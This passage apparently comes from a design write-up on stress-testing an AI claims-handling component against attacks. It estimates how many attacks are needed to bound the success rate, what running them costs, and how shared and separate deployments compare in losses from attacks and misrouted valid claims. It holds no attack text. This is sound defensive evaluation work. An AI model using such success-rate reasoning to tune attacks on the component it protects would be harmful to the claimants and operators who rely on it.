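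Each test needs enough attacks to give a useful estimate of the success rate. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%). With 300 attacks, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Three channels and three pairs would then need 1,800 attacks per arrangement, or 7,200 for all four. At 1,000 tokens each and Jev's published price, running them all once would cost about 30 cents. Most of the effort goes into writing attacks that differ, because testing 300 rewordings of one idea reveals little about how the component would handle another.

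A comparison of shared and separate deployments has to include the cost of mistakenly sending valid claims to staff. Suppose that each month a shared context would let ten attacks take $50 each and send 200 valid claims to staff at $3 each, for a total of $1,100. Separate deployments would limit the attacks to $5 each but send 400 valid claims to staff, for a total of $1,250, so splitting would cost $150 more a month. If an attacker shared a working message and successful attacks rose to 100 a month, the shared context would cost $5,600 and the separate deployments $1,700.
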